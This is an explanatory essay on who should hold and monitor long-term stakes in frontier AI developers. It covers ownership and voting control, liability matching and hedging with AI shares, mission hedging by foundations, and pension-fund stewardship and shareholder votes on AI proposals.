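# Who should hold and monitor long-term stakes in frontier AI

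## Holding, owning and monitoring frontier AI, and who does each now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the few companies that build them. Five American companies account for much of it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Over the coming decades, their systems may bring large gains and do large harm, quite possibly at the same time and to different people. Who should own these companies, who should be able to overrule their managers, and who should monitor them? Pension funds, states, foundations and regulators all have advocates, who usually argue that these are long-horizon institutions, with obligations or purposes that run for decades.

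Until 2026 an ordinary saver could buy shares in Alphabet and Meta but had almost no way to invest in SpaceX, Anthropic or OpenAI. SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, including just under $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold shares, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven chip and computing companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid about $26.0 billion more for shares in a private sale at the same price. In June OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, applied confidentially for a listing, according to Dina's *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (2026). It has not listed yet. By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the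 Financial Times.

When an AI developer goes public, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in it. At Anthropic, public shareholders have a financial claim on the company but only a minority of the votes.

### Four things that people run together

Exposure is the extent to which a person or institution gains or loses from how AI turns out, whether or not they own anything. A translator whose clients switch to a chatbot has a lot of exposure, even without owning any shares. Companies also have exposure beyond their shareholdings. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, nearly 11 percent of its total sales, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). At the end of that quarter, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions, which is not additional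 income. Even if Microsoft sold all its OpenAI shares, it would still lose a lot if OpenAI couldn't pay its bills.

A cash-flow right is a claim on a company's profits or on the value of its shares, and it need not come with a vote. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which takes its figures from the final prospectus (the legal document that describes a share sale to its buyers). Both stakes are entirely in a class of stock without general votes. At $83 a share, they were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Both companies also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing ones.

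A control right is the power to elect directors or to vote on or block major decisions, and it can exist without any financial interest. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, but its special class of stock carries no economic rights and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

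A count of formal votes, though, understates what Amazon and Google could do as suppliers if they wanted to. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Lichtenberg, who gives these figures, also cites a warning to investors in the prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, adds that suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and over what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them as pressure.

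Monitoring is getting information about a developer's conduct and having some way to act on it. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's, can read documents, test models and raise an alarm, but has no shares or vote. The way to act can be as weak as a letter to the board or as strong as stop authority, the power of a named person or body to halt a training run, a release or a deployment. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a safety and security committee that can halt a model's release. An investor with a few percent of the shares does not have that power, even if it is well informed.

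People arguing about who should own AI tend to move from one of these to another. Some argue that every citizen should own shares because AI will affect every citizen. But a share pays its owner something if the companies do well, and gives the owner no information about whether a model is safe to release. Others assume that a government that owns shares in a developer will monitor it more closely, but Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries that such a government would be slower to open an investigation into the company.

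### The candidates

Pension funds invest contributions now to pay retired workers later, and index funds buy every company on a published list. Together they own part of nearly every large listed company. Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth, often from oil or trade surpluses. A citizens' fund would hold shares for a whole population and provide dividends or public services. The closest existing example is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which distributes returns on resource wealth to the state's residents. Sovereign and citizens' funds are both public wealth funds, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake, which such a fund might hold. Trusts and foundations hold shares or votes for a stated purpose and have no owners of their own to satisfy. Regulators hold no shares and get their power from statute.

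Some of these bodies have already invested in frontier AI. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). OpenAI lists MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, and accounts advised by the asset manager T. Rowe Price among the co-leaders of its large 2026 funding round. Savers with money in such accounts may have owned a little of OpenAI for months without knowing it.

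### Who holds which right in December 2026

Anthropic put 1.127 billion shares on sale to the public in November, roughly 8 percent of the 13.3 billion or so outstanding that Lichtenberg's figures imply. The seven co-founders have about 1.7 billion, according to the list in Financial Express. That is at most about an eighth of the company, because the count includes stock options and some shares that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does not own but votes under proxies. Amazon owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted all of them, but it can convert only while its stake stays at or below 12 percent, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing.

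OpenAI's ownership is harder to determine. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that founded the company, owned about 26 percent in October 2025. According to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held equity worth $140.2 billion at the end of that year, plus rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, and issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages. Microsoft's stake fell from about 27 percent after the October 2025 restructuring to 25 percent in June 2026 and 24 percent in September. The Foundation's stake has probably fallen too, unless its rights to more shares have offset the dilution.

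The only figures for the other investors come from a leaked, unconfirmed list from April 2026, which Particle News reported on. It lists the Japanese investor SoftBank at 11.66 percent, Nvidia at 3.47 percent, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with no shares. It also lists Microsoft at 26.79 percent, well above the June figure, so the other figures are likely to be out of date too.

| Company | Cash-flow rights | Control rights |
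| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (unlisted) | OpenAI Foundation about 26% in October 2025, plus rights to more shares, per Slashdot; Microsoft 24% in September 2026, per Infobae; SoftBank 11.66% and Nvidia 3.47% in April 2026, unconfirmed, per Particle News | The Foundation appoints and removes the directors |
| Anthropic (listed November 2026) | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4%, slightly less after the underwriters' extra shares; co-founders an eighth at most; the rest with funds, employees, other companies and the public | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; a company of the co-founders casts 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other three seats, per Zinner |
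| Alphabet (listed) | Mostly funds and other public shareholders | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin cast about half the votes, through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta (listed) | Mostly funds and other public shareholders | Founder Mark Zuckerberg casts a majority of the votes, also through ten-vote shares |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI (listed June 2026) | Elon Musk the largest holder; early investors, employees and, since June, the public | Musk, who had a majority of the votes before the listing |

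Pension funds and index funds have the best claim to be long-term owners, but they have almost no control over these companies. They can buy as much of the cash flow as they want, at least at the listed companies. But if every such fund in the world wanted to replace one of these boards, they would lose the vote at Meta, and also at SpaceX if Musk kept his majority through the listing. At Alphabet they would need nearly every vote that Page and Brin do not cast. At Anthropic they could not fill even one seat against the founders' wishes, and at OpenAI the Foundation decides.

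The suppliers Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft all invested in OpenAI's 2026 round, and all three also own part of its competitor Anthropic. Lina Khan opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency. Lichtenberg quotes her as saying in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

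A stock market listing makes a company a little easier to monitor, because US law requires it to publish a good deal before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had to describe its suppliers' conflicts of interest, its spending commitments and its voting arrangements. The cover of its filing also carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has not ruled on whether the document is accurate or adequate. A prospectus doesn't list every owner either. Amazon and Alphabet are the only large holders named in Anthropic's. Investors with less than 5 percent stay anonymous unless they are selling, so GIC's stake is public only through the press. OpenAI is unlisted and publishes less. Outsiders learn Microsoft's share of it from Microsoft's quarterly reports, and the Foundation's figures for the end of 2025 became public eleven months late.

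### Five kinds of harm

The right candidate for the job depends on which harms one fears. Kalash lists the worries that have soured the public on big technology companies: jobs, misinformation, copyright, surveillance, concentrated wealth, energy use and the influence of unelected executives. For questions of ownership, sorting the harms by what people stand to lose is more useful, and most fall into five kinds.

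When AI does work that people used to do for pay, workers lose income, and states lose the income tax and pension contributions that went with it. Because these losses are financial, money can in principle make up for them, provided that those who lose out can get a share of someone's gains. The gains may take a while to show up as profit. Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), but it still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. For now, its shareholders' gains depend on the share price.

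A market crash would hurt people in nearly the opposite circumstances, when AI earns too little to pay for what the companies have promised to buy. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and large suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a customer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Within a few weeks of listing, Anthropic's shares dipped below $83 and then climbed to 45 percent above that price. A worker who buys AI shares as insurance against losing her job therefore takes on more of this risk, and if the crash brings a recession, she could lose her job and her savings together. Kalash adds that taxpayers could lose too, since a government with a stake might feel bound to rescue the company.

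Concentrated power is a non-financial risk, meaning a possible harm that is not mainly a loss of money. A few founders, a government or a cloud company could gain the power to make decisions for everyone else, and the share price might well rise as they did. The control column of the table shows on a small scale how this could start, though voting control of a company gives far less power than control of a country.

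AI can contribute to deaths and the loss of rights. A model might help someone plan an attack, a patient might get the wrong treatment on a system's advice, or a government might watch or detain a person because software flagged him. Courts can award damages for some of these harms, and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI systems and does not require the victim to prove fault. Damages help a family with its bills but cannot undo a death, and a person who has lost the right to speak or vote may have no court to go to.

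The remaining kind is extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI systems. People disagree widely about how likely it is. A shareholder's right to cash flows is only worth something while there are companies, markets and courts to honour it. If everyone is dead, a pension fund has nobody to pay, and if humans have permanently lost control of AI systems, it may be unable to collect what it is owed.

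## The financial argument for matching long liabilities with AI assets

Lost wages and lost tax revenue are the harms from AI that financial tools may be best suited to address. Insurers and pension funds have long practised matching, or holding assets whose payments or value move with their future obligations. The argument for having long-horizon institutions own AI companies extends that practice. If AI will change what an institution owes, or what its members earn, the institution should own something that AI makes more valuable at the same time. Matching works very well with bonds, for reasons that only partly apply to shares.

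### A debt due in 25 years

Suppose a pension fund must pay out $100 million in 25 years. To see whether it has enough money today, its managers calculate the present value of the debt, which is the amount that would grow to $100 million by then at the current interest rate. At 4 percent a year, that is $100 million divided by 1.04^25, or about $37.5 million. At 3 percent it is about $47.8 million, because money grows more slowly and the fund needs more at the start. So if interest rates fall from 4 to 3 percent, the present value of the debt rises by 27 percent, even though the fund still owes the same $100 million.

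A fund that kept its $37.5 million in cash would now be about $10 million short, and at 3 percent its cash would grow to only $78.5 million by the due date. A fund that had bought a 25-year zero-coupon bond, which pays a single sum at the end, would still have enough. The bond pays $100 million on the day the debt is due, so its price also rises by 27 percent. If rates rise to 5 percent instead, the bond and the debt both fall in value to about $29.5 million.

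Duration is the average time until an asset's payments arrive, weighted by each payment's present value. It also roughly measures how far the asset's price moves when interest rates change. The zero-coupon bond has a duration of 25 years. Dividing that by 1.04 gives a predicted price rise of 24 percent for a one-point fall in rates, a little under the true 27 percent because the relationship between price and rates is curved. Ordinary bonds have durations shorter than their lives because they pay interest along the way. At 4 percent, a bond bought at face value and paying interest once a year would have to run for about 83 years to have a duration of 25 years.

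Frank Redington, an actuary at the Prudential, gave the general rule. Immunisation, as Redington (1952), in *Review of the Principles of Life-Office Valuations*, used the word, means investing so that a general change in interest rates does not hurt a fund's existing business. He started from assets and debts of equal present value, $V_A = V_L$, and asked what else must hold if the interest rate $\delta$ moves a little:

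$$\frac{dV_A}{d\delta} = \frac{dV_L}{d\delta}, \qquad \frac{d^2V_A}{d\delta^2} > \frac{d^2V_L}{d\delta^2}.$$

Assets and debts should have the same duration, and the asset payments should be spread more widely around that average than the debt payments. For instance, the fund could put half its money in a 10-year zero-coupon bond and half in a 40-year one, which keeps the average at 25 years. If rates fall to 3 percent, the bonds are worth about $48.3 million against a debt of $47.8 million. If rates rise to 5 percent, they are worth about $29.8 million against $29.5 million.

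Redington made only modest claims for immunisation. He assumed that every maturity paid the same rate of interest, and a fund using his method has to keep trading as time passes and rates change. He also pointed out that immunisation works "against profit as well as loss", apart from small gains like the ones above. Wallas's *Immunization* calls the theory "a very rough guide to investment policy", even for bonds.

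### A share has no due date

Redington's calculations cover only fixed-interest securities, but he also described matching more widely, as making assets "equally as vulnerable as the liabilities to those influences which affect both". The case for AI shares relies on this wider meaning, with AI as the influence. It cannot rely on the calculations, because shares carry no promised payments.

If the fund puts its $37.5 million into AI shares and they return 8 percent a year, it will have about $257 million when the debt falls due. If they return zero, it will still have $37.5 million, and if the companies fail, it may have nothing. The bond was useful because it matured on the right day for the right amount. Shares can't do this because they never mature, which is also why people call them long-dated assets. Analysts can estimate a share's duration from the dividends they expect, but nobody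 owes the shareholder those dividends. Redington treated the extra yield on shares as a kind of insurance premium, which a life office should set aside against the losses that come with it.

So even if AI caused only financial harm, AI shares would be a much looser match than the bond. Supporters of the idea need other reasons, and they have two decent ones.

### Holders who need not sell

The fund in the example owes nothing for 25 years, so if its shares halve in value in the third year, it doesn't need to sell at the low price. A household that has just lost a salary may have to. Investors usually want a discount on assets that are volatile or hard to sell, and an institution that can wait gets the discount while being little affected by either problem. Shares in an unlisted developer such as OpenAI are an obvious candidate for this kind of investment. On this view, pension funds, sovereign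 funds and foundations are the natural owners of AI companies because they can keep their shares through a crash that would force others to sell.

Being able to wait does not make the final sum more certain, though. Suppose a share's yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 30 percent. Uncertainty then grows with the square root of time, so it is five times as large over 25 years as over one. An ordinary run of good or bad luck would multiply or divide the final sum by about 4.5. Redington wrote of an "expanding funnel of doubt" about future interest rates, but he thought it widened little between ten years ahead and thirty. On these assumptions, the funnel for a share price keeps widening. A fund that is able to wait can survive the third year and still be badly short in the twenty-fifth. It may also become unable to wait if a sponsor or regulator makes it fill the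 gap early.

### Owning what might replace you

The other reason is that AI shares may be a hedge, a holding that pays more when its owner is otherwise worse off. Most people's wealth is mainly their ability to work. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, put labour's share of value added in industrialised economies at roughly 60 percent. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes AI as "artificial labour", which does tasks that would otherwise need workers but which people can own and accumulate like machinery. A translator cannot sell her future wages today, but she can buy some AI shares, which may gain value if AI reduces those wages.

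How much should she buy? The standard answer is the minimum-variance hedge ratio,

$$h^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)},$$

where $L$ is the obligation, or here the loss she has to make good, and $A$ is the gain on the asset. The top of the fraction measures how far the two rise and fall together. The bottom measures how much the asset swings for any reason at all. She should hold more if the shares reliably pay when she loses work, and less if most of their movement has nothing to do with her. This is the value of $h$ that makes the variance of $L - hA$ as small as possible. For the pension fund and its bond, loss and gain move one for one, so $h^*$ is 1 and no risk remains. In other cases the best hedge removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the variance, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $L$ and $A$. With a correlation of 0.3, that is only 9 percent.

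Suppose she faces three equally likely futures. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Future | Lost earnings | Gain on $100,000 of AI shares | Net loss if she holds $20,000 of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes her work and developers profit | 60 | +100 | 40 |
| AI takes her work, but competition keeps profits low | 60 | −50 | 70 |
| AI disappoints and she keeps her work | 0 | −50 | 10 |

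The covariance is 1,000 and the variance of the shares is 5,000, so the ratio is 0.2 and she should hold $20,000. That reduces the variance of her losses by a quarter, even though the shares earn nothing on average. But it makes her worst outcome worse, because if AI takes her work and competition eliminates the developers' profits, she loses half her savings as well as her earnings.

In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, studies how such hedging might affect share prices. He wrote the preface and had AI agents produce the rest, and he warns that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written. The pricing model is simpler. It defines a "singularity" as a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes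 25 percent less. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth. If investors put the chance of a singularity at 1 percent a year and ignore extinction, they will pay 26.5 times current dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If one singularity in five ends in extinction, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because nobody is left to collect dividends in those cases.

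At such prices the insurance is expensive, and it is also partial, because much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that do not exist yet, and the household cannot buy those stakes. Anthropic's listing has since let households buy some equity that was private, but they still cannot buy shares in companies that have not been founded. Chen also treats the household's loss as an input to the model, so the paper can explain why AI shares might be expensive but not how much of a worker's loss they would cover. As evidence, Chen notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen roughly 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. Investors would have produced the same pattern if they had simply expected technology companies to earn more, and Chen accepts that earnings growth accounts for part of it.

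A government could instead tax AI owners afterwards. In Chen's most extreme case, output grows tenfold but the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share, so its consumption halves. A 30 percent tax on AI owners would leave it with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27 percent of the proceeds. This doesn't require anyone to buy shares in advance, but the government must still be able to tax the owners.

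### Foundations that invest in what they oppose

Some foundations have a different reason to own companies they worry about. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Brigitte Roth Tran, then also at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether a foundation that fights lung cancer should own tobacco shares. She concluded that it might want more of them than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she called "mission hedging". If smoking increases, tobacco shares go up and the foundation has more to spend when there is more to do.

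In her model a foundation invests its endowment, an outside shock changes both the returns and the amount of harmful activity, and the foundation then spends what it has on reducing the harm. For an endowment of one unit, the benefit of shifting a little money from asset $k$ to asset $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\, r_j - r_k) + E[U_A]\,E[r_j - r_k],$$

where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the two returns and $U_A$ is the value to the foundation of one more dollar. The second term is the ordinary preference for higher returns. The first rewards an asset that pays when an extra dollar does more good. It is positive only if money really does go further as the problem grows. An anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit has this property, because with more smokers the same campaign helps more people.

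Institutional Investor's *Why Endowments and Foundations Should Invest in Bad Companies* compares the strategy to the way company pension plans hedge their liabilities. The comparison is fair, though a foundation's "liability" is a need it has chosen to meet, not a debt. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that this is "a specific strategy for specific foundations."

Hauke Hillebrandt extends the idea to AI and other causes in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*. His example is a $1 million endowment for work on climate change. Fossil fuel shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if warming is severe, while a diversified portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Each $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life in the mild case and 100 in the severe one. If the two cases are equally likely, the fossil fuel shares earn less on average ($35,000 against $50,000) but buy more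 healthy life (3,050 years against 2,750). With the same returns, they buy more only if a dollar does more than four times as much good in the severe case as in the mild one.

For AI, a donor would buy shares in developers and spend the gains on safety work if progress turned out to be fast. Unlike the translator's hedge, which has to compensate for a loss, the donor's only has to make a catastrophe less likely, so the donor doesn't need to put a price on the harm. But the money has to arrive while it can still help, and Hillebrandt concedes that shares might keep rising after it is too late to do much. A reader of his essay raised the opposite problem, that a scandal foreshadowing worse dangers could push AI shares down just as safety work became urgent. Hillebrandt replied that a donor should own several companies and that scandals unrelated to the industry's real progress tend to have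 little effect on share prices. That seems plausible for his example, a fatal self-driving car crash, but less so for an accident that leads governments to halt the most capable systems.

He also requires that buying the shares not help the company much. That mostly holds when a donor buys existing shares from another investor. But nearly all the money from Anthropic's November offering went to the company, so a donor who bought shares in it was financing the company directly, though someone else might well have bought them if the donor hadn't.

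### From holding to watching

An investor can hold a hedge for decades without reading a safety report. Two classic papers on the theory of the firm link owning a company to monitoring it.

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered teams in which it is hard to see who is slacking. Someone has to monitor the team, but the monitor may slack too. Their solution was to let the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. This person, the residual claimant, loses money by failing to watch.

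Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), looked at companies whose managers have sold shares to outsiders. A manager who owns the whole company loses a dollar for every dollar she wastes. If she has sold 90 percent of it, she loses ten cents and the outside shareholders lose ninety. The shareholders therefore have reason to pay for audits, budget limits and well-designed salaries, as long as these save more than they cost. For AI, the hope is that a pension fund which expects to hold a stake in a developer for 30 years will object to a risk that raises this year's revenue but could ruin the company in year 15.

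Shareholders are residual claimants, so they have reason to watch for anything that reduces what is left after the company meets its other obligations. But if a model helps someone plan an attack, shareholders lose only what the company loses through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new laws. A fund with 1 percent of the shares also gets only 1 percent of the benefit of its own monitoring, so it may prefer to leave the work to others. The evidence on whether owners overcome this is mixed. Monitoring doesn't require a large stake, however. Roth Tran notes that, under the US rules when she wrote, holding $2,000 of shares for a year was enough to put a proposal to a shareholder vote.

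Hedging also conflicts with monitoring, because the better an investor is hedged against a harm, the less financial reason it has to prevent that harm. A perfectly immunised fund has no financial reason to care where interest rates go. Similarly, a worker whose shares fully made up for her lost wages would have no financial reason to resist being replaced, and neither would a fund acting for her.

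Ownership might still change a company's behaviour even if nobody monitors the company. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which companies automate too much because each one ignores most of the spending that disappears when its workers lose their wages. If workers receive part of the profits, they spend some of that money in the same industry, which gives each company slightly more reason to automate less. This reduces the excess automation but cannot eliminate it.

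### What has to be true

For the whole argument to work, from the bond to the watchful owner, four assumptions have to hold.

The loss must be measurable in money. The pension fund's loss is $100 million, and the translator can at least estimate a rough figure. A death or the loss of the vote has no sensible $L$ to put into the hedge ratio. Even unemployment is only partly a loss of income. Autor and Thompson also worry about purpose and community, and about whether democracy would last if most citizens came to be seen as claimants instead of contributors.

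Matching assumes that the asset will still pay when the loss occurs. In the translator's second future it doesn't, even without a disaster, because the gains from cheap AI go to her employer and its customers rather than to the developers. A government could also cap the developers' profits or take over the companies. In a catastrophe, there may be no market in which to sell the asset.

The people harmed must hold the asset, or someone must hold it for them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes an economy in which automation raises output but could raise or lower wages, so workers with no claim on dividends may not share in the gain. Telling them to buy shares is not much help, because people have to save before they can invest (World Economic Forum, 2025), and the translator needs $20,000 before she loses her job. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to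 a Post-Labour Economy*, workers save out of their wages, so the source of their savings shrinks as automation advances. Autor and Thompson's answer is "Universal Basic Capital", which would give everyone a stake in productive assets from birth. They prefer it to a basic income because it would not need continuous political support for redistribution.

Finally, the holder must be able to influence the outcome, which is necessary for oversight but not for a hedge. Outside shareholders have little voting power at the leading developers, so a pension fund that wants a developer to be safer has to persuade people it cannot remove.

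## Pension and index funds as owners of the whole market

A pension fund owns a little of an AI developer and a little of nearly everything else, so it loses money on its other holdings if the developer damages other companies. That gives it a distinct argument to put to the developer's managers. Robert Monks and Nell Minow, American advocates of shareholder rights, called such an investor a "universal owner" in *Corporate Governance* (1995). James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), arguing that a universal owner's returns depend more on the health of the whole economy than on one company beating its rivals. Such an owner therefore has a financial reason to care about pollution or education, which the shareholders of a single company can ignore.

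### When a fund should want a developer to wait

Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion, and one AI developer accounts for $1 trillion of that. Releasing a model early would add $50 billion to the developer's value, but fraud and cyberattacks using the model would cost the other listed companies a combined $80 billion on average. A founder with all her money in the developer gains from the early release. A fund that owns 1 percent of every company gains $500 million on the developer and loses $800 million on the rest, so it should want the developer to wait.

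In general, a fund is better off if the developer waits whenever

$$mD > sG,$$

where $G$ is the developer's gain from going ahead, $D$ is the damage to other listed companies, and $s$ and $m$ are the fractions the fund owns of the developer and of the others. For the founder, $m$ is close to zero, so almost no amount of damage to others changes the answer. For an index fund, $s$ and $m$ are about equal, and it should want whatever is best for all listed companies taken together.

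Diversification protects a fund from losses limited to individual companies, but buying shares in more companies doesn't protect it from losses that spread through the whole market. Economists call the risk of these market-wide losses systematic risk.

Madison Condon, a law professor, applied this reasoning to climate change in "Externalities and the Common Owner" (2020). She argued that diversified investors could rationally press oil companies to cut emissions even if this lowered those companies' share prices, because the rest of the portfolio would lose less to climate change. Jeffrey Gordon's "Systematic Stewardship" (2022) proposes a narrower role for index funds' stewardship, meaning their use of votes, talks with management and public pressure to change a company's conduct. Gordon thinks index funds are badly placed to improve individual companies and should focus on reducing systematic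 risks, since their investors gain if the market as a whole becomes safer.

AI seems to fit Gordon's category if one developer's failure could hurt many other companies. Federated Hermes' *Stewardship 2026 Outlook* (2025) also concludes that universal owners should help shape public policy. That page is marketing, but the point is a good one, because a fund can support a safety law without a developer's founder agreeing to it.

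### Voting policies and private talks

The easiest tool for a fund to use is a voting policy, a published document that sets out what could lose a company the fund's votes. It can't force a company to change by itself, but it makes a later vote against a director more credible. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in its proxy voting policy. Majority Action campaigns for this kind of stewardship, and a fund can raise AI with companies without mentioning it in a voting policy. Still, the finding covers most of the big American investors that could be universal owners. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have meanwhile dropped the firms that advised them on how to vote and announced that internal AI systems will make voting decisions.

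Two smaller American funds do have policies on AI. San Francisco's pension fund for city employees expects boards to disclose how they oversee AI, but it will generally vote against directors only if poor oversight has caused "material harm to shareholders". Vermont's pension commission has a similar test. Both policies require that the damage has already happened and that it hurt the developer's own shareholders. In the example above, the developer's shares went up, so neither fund would have reason to vote against its directors.

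Railpen, which runs pensions for British railway workers, comes much closer to universal ownership. Its policy mentions misinformation, discrimination, emissions and job losses. It will consider voting against the responsible director if a company's AI has had an "egregious social impact" and its governance was inadequate. Majority Action attributes the difference partly to law, because European and British investors work under broader ideas of fiduciary duty (the legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money one manages). American funds also face political attacks on environmental and social investing.

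Funds can also talk to managers privately. They may get information, and perhaps a change that the managers were half willing to make, but they cannot compel anything. Most of the talks that Majority Action describes were with companies far from frontier AI development. The California teachers' fund CalSTRS spoke to executives of 18 companies in 2025 about AI and jobs, in sectors such as retail, restaurants and health care. Federated Hermes concentrates on smaller makers of application software, partly because their managers are easier to reach. A coalition led by Amundi, Fidelity International and two other managers does talk to the largest technology companies, asking them for ethical principles, board oversight and assessments of AI's effect on human rights.

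Nobody outside can see what such meetings achieve. Voting leaves a public count.

### The votes on AI

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that an investor puts on the ballot at a company's annual meeting. In the United States most are advisory, so even a majority vote does not bind the board, although directors who ignore one may lose votes when they next stand for election. In the 2025 season shareholders voted on 18 AI proposals. Majority Action counts eight that won more than 20 percent of the votes of independent shareholders, including five that won more than 30 percent.

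The next table shows vote results from Meta and Alphabet in 2026 and Microsoft in December 2025. The figures come from the vote counts of Meta (2026) and Microsoft (2025) and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis based on Alphabet's filing. The last column gives the estimated result without the votes of founders and other insiders who hold ten-vote shares. The Meta estimate comes from *Meta AGM Results*, a post on the Mr. CorpGov blog.

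| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour | Estimate without insiders' ten-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
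| Alphabet | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Microsoft | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 13.4% | No such shares |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | No such shares |

Two days after Meta's meeting, UAO Research (2026), a newsletter for universal owners, reported a higher figure, about 27 percent, for the AI proposal with the most support. In Meta's own count, the proposal that got 27.1 percent asked for an annual vote on executive pay.

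The strongest AI proposal at Meta got 503.7 million votes, with 4,446.9 million against. Mark Zuckerberg had about 3,418.9 million votes, and the blog assumes that he cast them all against. That leaves 1,028.0 million other votes against, so

$$\frac{503.7}{503.7 + 1{,}028.0} \approx 32.9\%.$$

The blog's number for Zuckerberg is plausible, because the ten-vote shares represented at the meeting carried 3,423.1 million votes in total. On the same assumption, 87.3 percent of the other votes supported the proposal on executive pay.

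Zuckerberg did not defeat the AI proposals on his own. Meta's other shareholders were willing to vote against management on pay, but about two-thirds of their votes went against even a proposal for a report on AI data. Alphabet's outside shareholders similarly gave an estimated 95.9 percent of their votes to a proposal for one vote per share, but only 37.6 percent to one on AI data. At Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, a proposal on the same subject received only 13.4 percent of the vote.

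UAO Research also thought support was rising, but it had used the mistaken 27 percent figure as the high point. When Alphabet shareholders voted again on the AI data proposal in 2026, support fell from 12.3 to 12.2 percent.

Proposals do better when they connect AI to an older cause. At Microsoft in 2025, a proposal for a report on human rights checks won 26.3 percent of the vote, and one on running data centres in countries with poor human rights records won 27.5 percent. Shareholders vote again on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the new version of the human rights proposal concerns whether customers such as armies are misusing Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Its backers hold more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million a year earlier but still a tiny fraction of the company. They also cite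 a claim that 56 percent of non-insider investors at Palantir, a data analysis company with many government customers, voted for a human rights assessment. If that is correct, a proposal on a subject close to AI could win a majority of outside investors.

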